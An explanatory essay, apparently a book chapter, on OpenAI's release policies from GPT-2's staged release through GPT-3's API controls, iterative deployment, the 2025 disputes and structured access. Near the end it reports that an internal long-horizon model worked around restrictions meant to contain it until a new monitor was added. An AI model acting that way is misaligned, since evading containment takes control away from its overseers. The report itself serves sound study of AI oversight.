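The strongest evidence for the charge is that OpenAI gave journalists early access. It could have given a dozen researchers the same access on the same terms, and it is hard to think of a safety reason for preferring reporters. Most likely, OpenAI was running a press campaign and did not think enough about how researchers would react.

On balance, the decision looks sincere, and OpenAI publicised it on purpose. The prospect of new investors may have made the publicity more welcome, but the critics produced no internal messages or investor documents from that winter that could show whether it did. Lowe, who knew many of the people involved, admitted that outsiders had to take OpenAI at its word. He added that the issue OpenAI raised would deserve an answer even if greed or hype had been the main motive, which seems right. People still argue about OpenAI's intentions. In 2025 Brundage,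 who had left by then, accused the company of "rewriting" the history of the GPT-2 launch (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

### An ordinary step forward

Lipton made the best-known case that GPT-2 was nothing special, in a blog post that Zeus News republished. In 2018 the Allen Institute for AI had released ELMo, a large language model that improved results on many language tasks, and Google had followed with BERT. OpenAI then trained a bigger model on a bigger dataset. Lipton thought the work was good and GPT-2's long passages were more coherent than earlier ones, but he called it a "science-as-usual" advance that any of tens of equally strong labs might have produced within a month or two.

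He concluded that withholding GPT-2 made sense only if OpenAI's technology was different from everyone else's, and that it was not. He still considered the risk of such technology real, as he had since 2015, when he trained a network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

Other researchers made the same point with a joke. One tweeted that GPT-2's perplexity (lower is better) on WikiText-103, a test built from Wikipedia articles, was 0.8 lower than the previous record, and added, "So it's dangerous now". Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied with a different test in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. The scores below come from OpenAI's announcement.

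| Test | Previous record | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.3 | 17.48 |
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 99 | 8.6 |
| LAMBADA, last word correct | 59.2% | 63.2% |

The joke uses only the first row, while Zelikman discussed the first two. He wrote that both tests measure how well a model handles long passages, and that people considered WikiText-103 much easier. Judging by perplexity on LAMBADA, he wrote, GPT-2 had come by far the closest of any program to anticipating long texts. He also pointed out that the previous record-holder on WikiText-103 had trained on that collection, while GPT-2 had not.

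The third row makes the comparison less impressive. It comes from the same test as the second, yet GPT-2 got only four more answers in a hundred right. Perplexity depends on the probability a model gives to the correct word, and it falls a lot when the model stops giving correct words a probability near zero. So GPT-2 was badly wrong much less often, which may well be what makes a page of text coherent. But the elevenfold improvement in perplexity probably overstates GPT-2's advance, because the old record apparently dated from 2016 and Zelikman had no LAMBADA score for Transformer-XL, the strongest recent rival.

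Howard and Lowe agreed that GPT-2 contained no new algorithm, but thought this objection missed the point. Lowe, who had worked on dialogue systems, remembered searching through one system's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. He thought that if he had shown a colleague GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns the day before the announcement, the colleague would not have believed that a machine wrote it. Howard argued that the hard part of technology is usually showing that something is possible. He had been warning about the misuse of such models for some time, and thought people started to listen only when OpenAI showed them one.

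A communication researcher at Northwestern University made a similar point in a comment under Lipton's post, suggesting that experts had forgotten how astonishing such text was to everyone else. Lipton agreed that the public should know the state of the art but thought a splashy press release was a bad way to tell them.

The experts and the laypeople were answering different questions. Lipton judged that GPT-2 added little to the research literature. But the risk depends on what a person can do with the finished model, and a routine increase in size can change that a good deal. His argument bears more directly on whether withholding the model could work. If tens of labs were about to publish the same thing, OpenAI would gain very little time. Another reader objected that OpenAI had only ever claimed to be gaining a little time and starting a discussion. Lipton replied that attempting to address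 a problem was not the same as solving it, and that a PR stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion. Lipton's forecast was too fast, since six months passed before anyone published a near-equivalent of the full model.

### Open science

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at The Gradient, thought OpenAI was right to worry about misuse but wrong to withhold the model. In his Gradient essay *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, he divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that governments have to restrict the materials for nuclear weapons because knowing about the bomb does not protect anyone from fallout, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that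 photographs could be faked. Photoshop later made this possible on ordinary computers, and society survived because everyone had heard of Photoshop.

The Photoshop argument is the most interesting one against OpenAI, but it supports a public demonstration more than a release of the weights. Zhang wanted knowledge of the technology's power to be as public as possible. OpenAI's press campaign spread that knowledge further than posting the weights on GitHub would have, so anyone who accepts the argument should be fairly pleased with the coverage. Zhang's answer was that artists and hobbyists build things with open models that reach people who never read a research blog. Howard likewise thought that tools remain "abstract and mysterious" to people who cannot use them. OpenAI had published the smallest model, so people could experiment with that, though not with the version that caused the worry.

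Zhang also argued that the model did not write well enough to be dangerous. He noticed that Ovid's Unicorn seemed to have both one horn and four, and suspected that OpenAI had chosen an absurd prompt because such a prompt hides nonsense in the answer. But he corrected part of his case after Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's lead author, told him that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of samples. The samples on the right page were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories.

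Zelikman, replying to Zhang, argued that text was unlike photographs because people online mostly use pictures to illustrate claims and words to make them. Learning to distrust all text from strangers would therefore do harm that Photoshop had not. Websites might have to verify every user, which would end anonymity. People might talk only within small circles of friends, or write at greater length to prove they were human, though that would work only until models improved.

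Zelikman was most worried about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. People had been able to spot fake comments supporting the American government's repeal of its net-neutrality rules because the comments followed nearly the same template. A language model could word each one differently. He conceded that governments and large companies could train their own models, and that somebody would probably publish a copy within months. He still thought it useful to have the argument over a model with limited consequences, and titled one section of his article "Legislation Needs Hype".

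The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, criticised how OpenAI had gone about it, whether or not the decision was correct. It had several complaints:

- OpenAI had published a list of general risks and no rigorous assessment of them.
- By keeping the model from academics, it stopped independent researchers from checking those risks.
- Private labs already have reasons to keep their work secret, and the expectation of openness is one of the few pressures on them to publish. If OpenAI made secrecy respectable, others would follow.
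- "Responsible disclosure" was a bad analogy, because nobody can issue a fix for people's willingness to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for release.

OpenAI met some of these complaints during 2019. It published the full model within nine months and reported its tests, though much later than the EFF wanted. It never solved the problem with the analogy, since detectors were the nearest thing to a fix and OpenAI did not think they were good enough. It is harder to say whether OpenAI made secrecy respectable. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported that no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before. But Brundage pointed out that labs had often held back models and code without giving any reason, whereas OpenAI explained its decision. The EFF could reply that a secretive company would want a respectable reason for withholding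 its work.

Sam Charrington, host of the podcast TWiML, held a live panel with both sides a few days after the announcement. Anandkumar argued that withholding GPT-2 hurt students and researchers in marginalised communities, who had the least access to computing, and did little to stop malicious people, who could rebuild the model from the paper. Askell and Brundage defended the decision as a precaution and said OpenAI was considering a partnership programme for vetted researchers, which it started in May.

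Anandkumar's two points conflict slightly, because if the model was easy to rebuild, students could rebuild it too. Howard avoids this problem by estimating the cost. He thought rebuilding the model would take 80 graphics processors rented for a month, or about $50,000, and perhaps twice that with mistakes. That would exclude a small research group but not a foreign government, which he thought was the most likely source of a serious disinformation campaign. In that case, OpenAI was keeping GPT-2 from poor students and poor spammers, but not from the attackers he feared most.

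The delay was worthwhile only if the poor spammers would have done more harm in those nine months than the students would have done good. OpenAI found little sign of capable amateurs, which suggests that the delay mostly hurt the students. But the harm was temporary, and some of them could use Grover or the smaller GPT-2 models in the meantime.

Many researchers also thought that preventing misuse was not their job. One told Shevlane that misuse should be stopped where it happens, which is a matter for policy. A professor said that people can stab each other with pens, and that society decides whether a technology does harm. A Canadian PhD student said more candidly that everything he did was going to be "pretty harmful", but that somebody else would do it if he did not. Shevlane observes that these views are convenient for the people who hold them. Governments have more power than researchers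 to punish misuse, but a lab can still decide whether to publish its model.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor who studies disinformation, doubted that machine-written text would change much. In Berkman Klein Center's *Could 'fake text' be the next global political threat?* (2019), he said the most damaging fake news comes from political extremists and trolls, and concerns subjects that stir up deep hatred, such as immigration or election fraud. Being able to produce false text in bulk was "not likely to affect most forms of disinformation". On this view, OpenAI had misunderstood what limits propagandists, who already had enough text but needed a story that people wanted to believe and a way to spread it.

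Howard expected much worse. He told The Verge that the technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with reasonable-sounding prose that would drown out everything else. Lowe argued that people are influenced by how many others seem to hold an opinion, even a silly one, so a government that can fake more supporters gains more influence. He thought automation would help both states that already pay people to write comments and groups that cannot afford to. Benkler and Lowe were partly talking about different things, because the quality of the writing matters more for spreading a false story than for faking a large crowd.

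Clark later conceded much of the critics' case. During the Covid-19 pandemic, in Weights & Biases' *Jack Clark — Building Trustworthy AI Systems*, he said OpenAI had made "a classic error". People who develop a technology see its second, third and fourth generations as clearly as the current one, and OpenAI's worries had really been about later models. There was little misuse of GPT-2, and some of the good uses were surprising, such as AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the model runs the story. Clark would still have released the model in stages, but would have studied its biases and possible misuses before the first release instead of between releases.

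Clark, who ran OpenAI's press strategy, conceded that the company had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2. He thought the worries were premature rather than wrong, so his concession does not settle whether OpenAI exaggerated the danger of language models in general. Much stronger models have been available for years, so the 2019 list of feared misuses can be compared with what propagandists have done.

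In May and August 2024, OpenAI announced it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence operations. One Russian operation, Doppelganger, used OpenAI's models to write comments and to translate and edit articles. The Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in August published articles on websites that posed as news outlets. In its May report, OpenAI said the campaigns it found had not meaningfully increased their engagement or reach by using its services.

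OpenAI's 2019 list was a fairly good forecast of what people would try. It included misleading news articles and fake social media posts, and these operations produced both. But the worry was about scale, and by OpenAI's account, producing text more easily had not brought the operators it caught in May a larger audience. This is roughly what Benkler would have predicted. The Russian and Iranian operators also had a far better model than GPT-2, so it is even less likely that GPT-2 would have transformed propaganda in 2019.

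A few campaigns are a small, biased sample. OpenAI can report only the operators it catches, and it has no records of people who run a downloaded model on their own machines. A successful campaign of fake comments would also go unnoticed. So the record is evidence against the prediction that machine text would drown out everything else, but weaker evidence about the quieter astroturfing Zelikman feared.

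OpenAI was able to investigate and ban these users because ChatGPT runs on its own servers, but it could not do the same to anyone who downloaded GPT-2.

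## API access to GPT-3 and iterative deployment

OpenAI first had this kind of control over its users with GPT-3, whose weights it never offered for download. In June 2020, about two weeks after publishing a paper on the model, it opened an application programming interface (API). Customers' programs sent text to OpenAI's servers, which ran GPT-3 and sent back its continuation of the text.

OpenAI had offered GPT-2's research partners a text-only interface as a stopgap while it decided whether to publish the model. It released GPT-3 only through an API and set no date for publishing the weights.

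API access was also more useful for GPT-3 than it would have been for GPT-2. Developers generally had to fine-tune GPT-2 for a particular task, which required access to its weights. GPT-3 could often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Someone who wanted it to turn rough notes into polite emails could type in three or four pairs of notes and emails, followed by new notes, and the model would usually continue the pattern. In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) described this as a way to "program" the model, and added that customers could also train it on their own data through the API. A business could therefore adapt GPT-3 without having a copy of it. Researchers who wanted to examine the model's internals, or run it without OpenAI monitoring them, benefited much less from API access.

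### The controls

OpenAI began with a private beta, for which developers had to apply and wait. It was free for the first two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). The first users included the search company Algolia, the study-app maker Quizlet, and Reddit. A separate programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020 and accepted very few. OpenAI gave priority to research on fairness and representation, and already had results from Middlebury, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The last two had produced Grover, whose lead author had criticised the handling of GPT-2, so OpenAI was not working only with institutions that had supported it.

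Developers with an account could experiment with GPT-3, but they needed a second approval to release an application to the public. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes three classes of use. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and forbade others, such as spam. It judged the rest case by case, including tools for writing social media posts. In February 2021, it clarified that tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts were not acceptable.

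For uses that OpenAI judged case by case, a key factor was how open-ended the application was. A tool that writes unlimited text from any prompt effectively gives its users GPT-3 without their having to apply for access, while a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions is of little use to a propagandist. OpenAI's reviewers also considered who the end users were and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

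The review seems to have been fairly light. On the pre-launch form, OpenAI told developers to link to a short video of the application handling several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate, state the longest input and output they allowed, and list their safeguards. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a question or a refusal. That was enough time to check an application's design, but probably not to find out how it would behave with thousands of users.

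OpenAI set tight length limits on some applications. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer quoted a rule under which OpenAI "sometimes" approved summarizers that accepted up to 150 tokens, about a paragraph. For article-writing tools, OpenAI asked developers to limit the user's own input to around 50 tokens, and it generally did not permit tools that wrote a paragraph or more of general text. These caps were meant to keep people from producing fake articles in bulk through a harmless-looking application. The price would not have prevented this, since the largest GPT-3 model cost roughly $60 per million tokens, or about four cents for a 500-word article.

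OpenAI supplied a free content filter that rated the model's output so that developers could block unsafe text. When it ended the waitlist in November 2021, OpenAI (2021) published a list of prohibited content, including hate speech, harassment, political campaigning, spam and malware. It banned some material, such as adult content, because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and it said it hoped to allow more as the filters improved.

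OpenAI dropped or loosened several of the controls within two and a half years. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) gives the dates for the review process.

| Control | How it worked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | Developers applied for an account and waited | OpenAI ended it on 18 November 2021 |
| Review of applications | Developers needed approval before launch | From October 2022 they could launch without waiting, and in November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring them to register |
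| Caps on output length | Applications could return only short texts | A pilot study found that they had little effect on violations |
| Quotas and rate limits | OpenAI limited how much text a developer could generate, and how fast | OpenAI still listed them among its methods in March 2022 |
| Content filter | Software rated the output for safety | OpenAI required it of most customers, and was testing filters for specific kinds of content in late 2021 |

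Volume was probably part of the reason OpenAI relied less on approval. Nine months after the launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*, the API served more than 300 applications and produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take 37,500 people working eight hours a day. OpenAI could review 300 applications by hand, but it had to leave most of the text to software.

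### How the controls worked in practice

The best-documented failure involved AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. The start-up Latitude launched it on the public GPT-2 in December 2019 and moved it to GPT-3 in July 2020. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most customers to use its filters but exempted Latitude, whose game it was promoting to showcase its technology. In April 2021, OpenAI's new monitoring system revealed that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

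Players revolted against Latitude's new moderation system. They complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning, and that staff would read private stories that involved only adults. One player, who had exploited a security flaw to download several hundred thousand stories, searched 188,000 of them and found that 31% contained sexually explicit words. Sexual content was a large part of how people used the game OpenAI had approved.

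The API had the advantage of letting OpenAI force a change within weeks, which it could not have done with the GPT-2 version of the game. But OpenAI took about nine months to notice such content, although players had been pointing it out online since the game's early months. It had also waived its main automatic safeguard for a customer that brought it good publicity. Monitoring raises a privacy problem that a downloaded model does not, because a company may read what its users write.

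OpenAI could also be strict where the harm was harder to see. Futurism reported in 2021 that OpenAI had told Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, to restrict his customisable chatbot or shut it down. One man had used the bot to imitate his dead fiancée. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the rules seemed arbitrary and had changed halfway through a project, so the application was no longer allowed. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, listed the risks of chatbots, such as wrong answers in a medical emergency or encouragement of self-harm. Someone answered that none of this explained the ban on romantic chatbots, which in their view only protected OpenAI from bad publicity. That is hard to rule out, because a company that hosts a model tends to get blamed for the model's output. It therefore has a reason to prevent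 embarrassment as well as harm, and users cannot easily tell which purpose a rule serves.

### Why an API?

OpenAI explained the decision in a set of questions and answers that it updated in September 2020. It gave three reasons for not publishing the models:

- Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could use them, whereas an API would bring them to small businesses.
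- It could respond to misuse more easily. It was hard to predict what people would do with the models, and it felt "inherently safer" to start small and broaden access than to release something it could not adjust later.

GPT-3's size was a good reason to offer an API, but not to keep the weights private. The model has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. Even at two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, far more than any single graphics processor of 2020 could hold. But OpenAI could have offered an API and also published the weights, and people without the hardware would have been no worse off. Only revenue and misuse were reasons against publishing the weights, since a rival could have sold access to a public GPT-3 and a spammer with enough money could have run it unsupervised.

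OpenAI was open about its commercial motive for the API, whereas in February 2019 it had no product to sell. The motive made its safety reasoning harder to assess. Withholding GPT-2 had brought OpenAI no sales and much hostility from researchers, but a company would have had reason to withhold GPT-3 whether it cared about misuse or only about income.

### The Microsoft license

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft announced that it had licensed GPT-3. Microsoft (2020) called the license exclusive in the title of its announcement, while OpenAI (2020) did not use the word and stressed that API customers would notice no difference. GeekWire reported that other companies could still use the model through the API, but only Microsoft would have access to its code and the advances behind it. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. GeekWire also quoted MIT Technology Review, which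 wrote that OpenAI was "supposed to benefit humanity" and was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world".

The license is consistent with OpenAI's safety argument, since Microsoft was unlikely to use GPT-3 for spam, and one large company with a security department is less likely to leak the model than a few hundred university labs. But it does show that risk was not the only factor in deciding who got the model. Microsoft, an investor, got access to GPT-3's internals to build products, while researchers with good reasons to study them did not. The researchers who had worried in 2019 that safety would become a respectable excuse for secrecy could reasonably feel they had been right.

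Both motives support the same policy, so the informative cases are those where they conflict, and the evidence there is mixed. OpenAI turned away paying customers, banned whole categories of popular applications and kept a waitlist for 17 months, all of which cost it money, yet it exempted Latitude from the filters. OpenAI probably took misuse seriously but made exceptions for business reasons, though a sceptic could say that the strict rules protected a young product's reputation.

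The same question comes up in OpenAI's current rules, which since November 2026 have explained in detail that customers may not use its models' output to train substitutes for them. OpenAI argues that such training can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is plausible, but a company worried about cheap competitors would also want this rule.

### What OpenAI said it had learned

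In March 2022, nearly two years after the API launched, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, a retrospective by Miles Brundage and seven colleagues. Its main finding was that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". The company had expected influence operations and focused its first guidelines and detection tools on misleading political content. The retrospective reported that OpenAI had since stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

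OpenAI also reported that capping the length of outputs had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. It had set the caps because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, and it discovered how little they did when it let a small number of customers generate longer texts. It came to think that short posts, which amplify misleading content or make it look popular, could be the greater risk.

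Existing tests of language models were also a poor fit for the problems OpenAI saw. Some were too narrow, measuring only gender bias about occupations, for example, while others lumped everything together as "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, although the problems came from text the model wrote freely, and some left out content that OpenAI had found was associated with misuse, such as erotica. OpenAI built its own measures and classifiers and used them to filter the training data of later models. It admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's data less aggressively than it might have because it had thought of the model as an internal research project, not a product. It had also been slow to address some kinds of misuse that it had no clear policy on.

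OpenAI also drew a more convenient lesson, that safety work can improve the product. It had developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow users' intentions, as safety research, and developers "overwhelmingly" preferred it to the original. The retrospective conceded that safety and commercial usefulness can conflict. Fully automated copywriting, for example, may benefit the people who sell the copy but be bad for everyone who reads the internet.

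OpenAI selected and reported all of this evidence itself. It did not say how many hundreds of actors it had stopped, how many it had investigated, or how it counted them. By late 2021 it had tens of thousands of developers, so hundreds of actors might mean that around one developer in a hundred misbehaved. But an "actor" could also be one of the far more numerous people using the developers' applications. OpenAI said it was looking for ways to share statistics on incidents, but gave none in the post. It also claimed to have reduced harm compared with "a more hands-off approach", but had no such approach to compare with.

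The surprising mix of misuse is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI could count only what it detected. Evidence from the quiet forums of 2019 had much the same limitation. Racist role-play is easy for a classifier to recognise, but a political comment written for a fake account looks like any other political comment, and someone running an influence operation would have had good reason to misdescribe the application. The retrospective is therefore good evidence that spam and abuse were common, but not much evidence that propaganda was rare.

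The result on output caps is more credible because OpenAI was admitting that its own rule had helped little. But the pilot involved a few customers OpenAI had chosen, who were probably less likely to misuse the API than the average applicant.

### Joint principles with Cohere and AI21

Three months later, OpenAI and two other companies that sold access to language models, Cohere and AI21 Labs, agreed on a preliminary set of principles. The statement, in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), has three parts:

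- To prohibit misuse, providers should publish rules against harms such as spam, fraud and astroturfing, and enforce them with measures such as rate limits, filters, monitoring and approval of applications.
- To reduce unintentional harm, they should evaluate their models thoroughly, limit bias in the training data, and document known weaknesses.
- To work with others, they should build diverse teams, publish what they learn about safety and misuse, and treat workers well, including the people who label disturbing text and should be able to opt out of a task.

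Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and CSET published statements of support. Percy Liang of Stanford, who had proposed an independent review board the month before, welcomed the principles but wrote that the legitimacy of the process mattered too, and that academia and civil society needed a larger role in it.

The principles were a modest step towards the coordination that Solaiman and colleagues had asked for in 2019, since competitors had publicly agreed on what a responsible provider does. But the principles mostly described what the companies were already doing, with no thresholds and no way to check compliance. They also did not cover when a company should decide not to release a model, or how companies should warn one another about upcoming models, which had been OpenAI's main difficulty with GPT-2. The three companies hoped the advice would be useful to developers who publish their weights.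 Parts of it could be, such as documenting weaknesses, but developers cannot rate-limit a model that runs on someone else's computer.

### Iterative deployment

By 2022 OpenAI called its method "continuous iteration", and later "iterative deployment". It releases a system in stages, studies how people use it, and improves the safeguards before widening access or releasing the next system. The retrospective lists the steps as analysing risks before release, starting with a small group of users, trying out risky uses with a few customers, monitoring usage, and reviewing what went wrong. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 this way in 2022, expanding access from 200 people to more than 1.5 million in about six months, according to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

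This resembles staged release, since both are gradual and both promise learning between the steps. The difference is in what OpenAI varies.

| | Staged release of GPT-2 | Iterative deployment of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| What changes at each step | The size of the model | Who may use the model, and for what |
| Where the model runs | On the user's computer | On OpenAI's servers |
| What OpenAI can observe | What people publish or discuss | What users type and what they get back |
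| What OpenAI can do about trouble | Cancel the next release | Restrict, change or withdraw the model |

The worst weakness of staged release was that small models may reveal little about large ones. Iterative deployment avoids this because a lab can observe a few hundred people using the full GPT-3. Their use may still reveal little about how the next hundred thousand people will use it, because the people who wait for approval are not the ones the lab is worried about.

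Iterative deployment also relies on the lab to slow down when it learns something bad, and outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from an ordinary product launch. OpenAI had discouraged developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3. On 30 November 2022, three weeks after it stopped requiring developers to register their applications, it opened ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot, to anyone who signed up. OpenAI would say that two years of experience and a better-behaved model justified this, and perhaps they did. But its own list recommended starting with a small group of users, and it skipped that step, at least outside the company.

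### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

In early 2025, OpenAI reinterpreted its 2019 approach to GPT-2 in light of iterative deployment. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If progress is that sudden, a lab can only practise for the moment by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now saw progress as continuous, and concluded that labs make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

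Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected on X. Nolan quotes him as saying that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said that "none of it" had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He also thought the new account set up a burden of proof under which a lab keeps shipping unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

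The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account of the motive. In the February announcement, OpenAI worried about ordinary misuse and did not mention a sudden leap. Staged release makes sense only if a smaller model teaches something about a larger one, a view that OpenAI said in 2025 it had come to later. Someone who expected a sudden leap would have had little reason to release the 355-million-parameter version. In September 2020, when OpenAI looked back on GPT-2 to explain the API, it said a key concern had been malicious use, such as disinformation, which is difficult to prevent once a model is public.

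OpenAI's account is also partly right, since practice for stronger models was part of the purpose in 2019. But norms take years to change, so that was a reason to start early whether progress was expected to be gradual or sudden. Jack Clark later admitted that OpenAI had been worrying about future generations of the technology, which suggests he expected progress to come in steps. Some staff may have privately expected AGI to arrive suddenly, and published documents could not rule that out.

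Brundage overstates his case when he calls the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. In February 2019 OpenAI had not yet committed to releasing the larger models. The release anticipated iterative deployment in its gradual pace and in how OpenAI shared lessons, but it lacked the control over users that makes the later method work. Brundage was also defending his own work, and OpenAI had its own interest in describing caution as something it had outgrown.

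OpenAI seems to have edited the passage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version in which OpenAI "didn't release the model". The page now reads "initially didn't release the model", which is more accurate and a little closer to Brundage's account.

The disagreement affects what a lab should do next time. If the caution over GPT-2 was a mistake based on a wrong theory, a lab that has dropped the theory can drop the caution too. If it was a reasonable precaution with an unfamiliar system, the fact that GPT-2 proved harmless is no argument against taking precautions again. Mowshowitz takes the latter view. He agrees with iterative deployment for now, but thinks it is a good policy only if a lab uses it partly to work out when to stop. He also argues that a lab can be much bolder when it keeps the model on its own servers, because it has better options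 if something goes wrong. The critics in 2019 were demanding the immediate release of GPT-2's full weights, which could not have been undone.

Others criticised iterative deployment itself. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that it works best with frequent releases and small changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's future systems might differ a lot from earlier ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, said that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. Trager's point is more serious for OpenAI because it challenges the assumption that future systems will resemble earlier ones. OpenAI partly concedes this in its own post, saying that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

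### OpenAI's release policy since 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for before releasing a model. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would no longer assess before release whether a model could persuade or manipulate people on a large scale. It would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring after release. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because of the risk of mass-produced deception, but by 2025 it no longer treated that risk as a reason to hold back a model.

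An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked Fortune not to name him, found the change reasonable. He said that persuasion is difficult to test before release and is a much vaguer danger than help with biological weapons. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. The campaigns that OpenAI had caught by then had gained little from its models, which supports the change. A large British experiment on political persuasion, which came out later that year, found that chatbots shift opinions, which counts somewhat against it.

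The framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is a new form of the 2019 replication argument, and Shevlane and Dafoe's objection applies equally, because every lab with such a clause can cite the others as justification.

Terms of service work only where the developer can enforce them. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. Unlike GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages, both sizes came out on the same day. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the level the framework calls "high". This was a more direct test than anything OpenAI did in 2019, when it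 waited to see what other people would do with each model. But OpenAI no longer tested for persuasion, and it cannot monitor people who use these models for propaganda on their own machines.

OpenAI has since used iterative deployment inside the company. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use, including working around restrictions meant to contain it. None of OpenAI's existing tests had caught this. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added a system that monitors the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

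OpenAI presented the episode as support for iterative deployment. It is a better example than GPT-2 or GPT-3 because the company found something alarming and stopped, which it never had to do during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. However, the account is again OpenAI's own, and the decision to resume also rested with the company. The episode also complicates the view that keeping a model on the developer's servers makes it safe, since the API was a defence against users who might misuse GPT-3 and the problem here came from the model.

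## Structured access

By 2022 OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for well over a year and had worked out many of its rules as problems arose. Shevlane saw the API as one example of a general method that other labs could use for other kinds of AI. He called the method structured access and defined it as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", which the developer builds through technical and often bureaucratic means. The controls should prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and stop people from getting around the limits by altering the system or building their own version.

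Since GPT-2, researchers had been debating which models, code and data a lab should publish and when. Shevlane thought the debate neglected the option of letting people use a model without publishing it. He wanted researchers to ask how a lab should structure access to a technology, and to treat publishing files as one part of that question.

Laboratories that print DNA to order already work this way. They have to screen orders because a customer could use the DNA to make a biological weapon. DNA printers are also becoming easier to get, so some people want manufacturers to build in locks that limit what the machines can print. These locks are harder to rely on than screening orders, because the buyer has the machine and plenty of time to break them. Developers have the same problem with a model that runs on the user's own computer.

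### Two kinds of control

Use controls govern who may use a system, for what purposes, and how. Shevlane divides them into software-level controls, which the developer builds into the system, and procedural controls, which apply to the people who want to use it. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, but this would also make the model worse for people who need medical knowledge for other purposes, such as nursing students and novelists. Alternatively, it could ask users what they want the model for and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis. This leaves the model intact, but someone has to screen users and detect false answers.

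Modification and reproduction controls stop users from undoing these restrictions. If the developer publishes the weights of the model that knows no medicine, someone can fine-tune it on medical textbooks. If the developer also publishes the training code and data, someone can repeat the training with different data, or change the loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training, so that it no longer penalises unsafe behaviour. Anyone who can rebuild the system can also get around vetting by offering it to people the developer turned away.

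Controls on use do little if users can alter or rebuild the model. Protecting the model also does little without controls on use, since a lab could guard its weights perfectly and still let anyone who pays generate spam or the kind of extremist text that Middlebury researchers got from GPT-3.

### The argument for keeping the file

A trained model is two things at once. It is a file, which people can inspect, copy and send to each other. It is also a tool, which can write the end of an essay or sort social media posts when a suitable computer runs it. From there, Shevlane's argument goes roughly as follows:

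1. A developer that publishes the file cannot take it back.
2. Anyone who has the file can pass it on, including to people the developer would have refused.
3. No amount of information about the model is enough for the good uses without also being enough for the bad ones.
4. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it.
5. A developer that worries about misuse should therefore offer the tool and keep the information.

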